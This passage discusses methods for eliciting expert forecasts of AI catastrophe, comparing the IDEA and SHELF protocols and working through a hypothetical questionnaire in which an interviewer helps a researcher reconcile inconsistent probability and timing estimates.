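For AI catastrophe, IDEA looks like the better choice. A SHELF group split evenly between estimates of 0.1% and 20% could perhaps be persuaded to agree on one curve, but a minister would learn more from seeing the split. Neither protocol specifies which time horizons to use. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda for the field, listed how best to organise group forecasting as an open question, and the choice of horizon is part of that question.

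### A worked questionnaire

Suppose an interviewer questions an AI researcher at the end of 2026. A "catastrophe" is an event in which AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The first three questions are nested, question 4 uses the other format, and question 5 covers a separate period. The last three questions are about value.

| Question | First answer | Final answer |
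|---|---|---|
| 1. Chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2030 | 3% | 3% |
| 2. Chance by the end of 2050 | 12% | 12% |
| 3. Chance by the end of 2100 | 12% | 17% |
| 4. Year by which the chance reaches 10%, or "never" | 2070 | 2045 |
| 5. If there is none by the end of 2050, chance between then and the end of 2100 | 8% | 6% |
| 6. Deaths if it happens | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 7. Share of the risk that doubling safety research for five years would remove | One tenth | One tenth |
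| 8. Deaths prevented in 2100 that are worth 100 prevented in 2030 | 200 | 200 |

The first answers conflict in two places. If the chance of catastrophe by 2050 is 12%, it must reach 10% by then, so 2070 can't be the year it reaches 10%. If there is also an 8% chance of catastrophe after a safe 2050, the total by 2100 is 19% (1 − 0.88 × 0.92), not 12%.

The interviewer starts with the dates, reading both answers aloud and asking the researcher to explain them. The researcher had thought question 4 asked when a catastrophe would most likely come, and changes the answer to 2045. Any year from 2031 to 2050 would have been consistent.

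Next the interviewer says, "You gave the same chance for 2050 and 2100, but you also gave 8% for the years between. What do you expect to happen in those years?" The interviewer shouldn't say that the 12% is too low, because a researcher who expects the danger to end by 2050 could keep the 12% and change the answer to question 5 to zero. This researcher replies that the late century didn't seem worth worrying about yet. That view is about importance and belongs in question 8, where the researcher has already applied a discount of about 1% a year, so letting it affect question 3 as well would count it twice.

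After reconsidering the later decades, the researcher settles on 6% for question 5 and 17% for question 3, which agree after rounding. The interviewer then shows the researcher that these answers imply a yearly risk of about 0.8% until 2030, 0.5% from then until 2050, and 0.1% afterwards. The researcher accepts the decline, reasoning that a world that has lived safely with powerful AI until 2050 has probably learned to control it.

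The interviewer keeps the first answers, the final answers and the reason for each change, so that other people can see how much the conversation changed them. Some researchers will be unable to choose between their conflicting answers. The interviewer should then record both figures and report a range of 12% to 19%, since the researcher never gave the midpoint.
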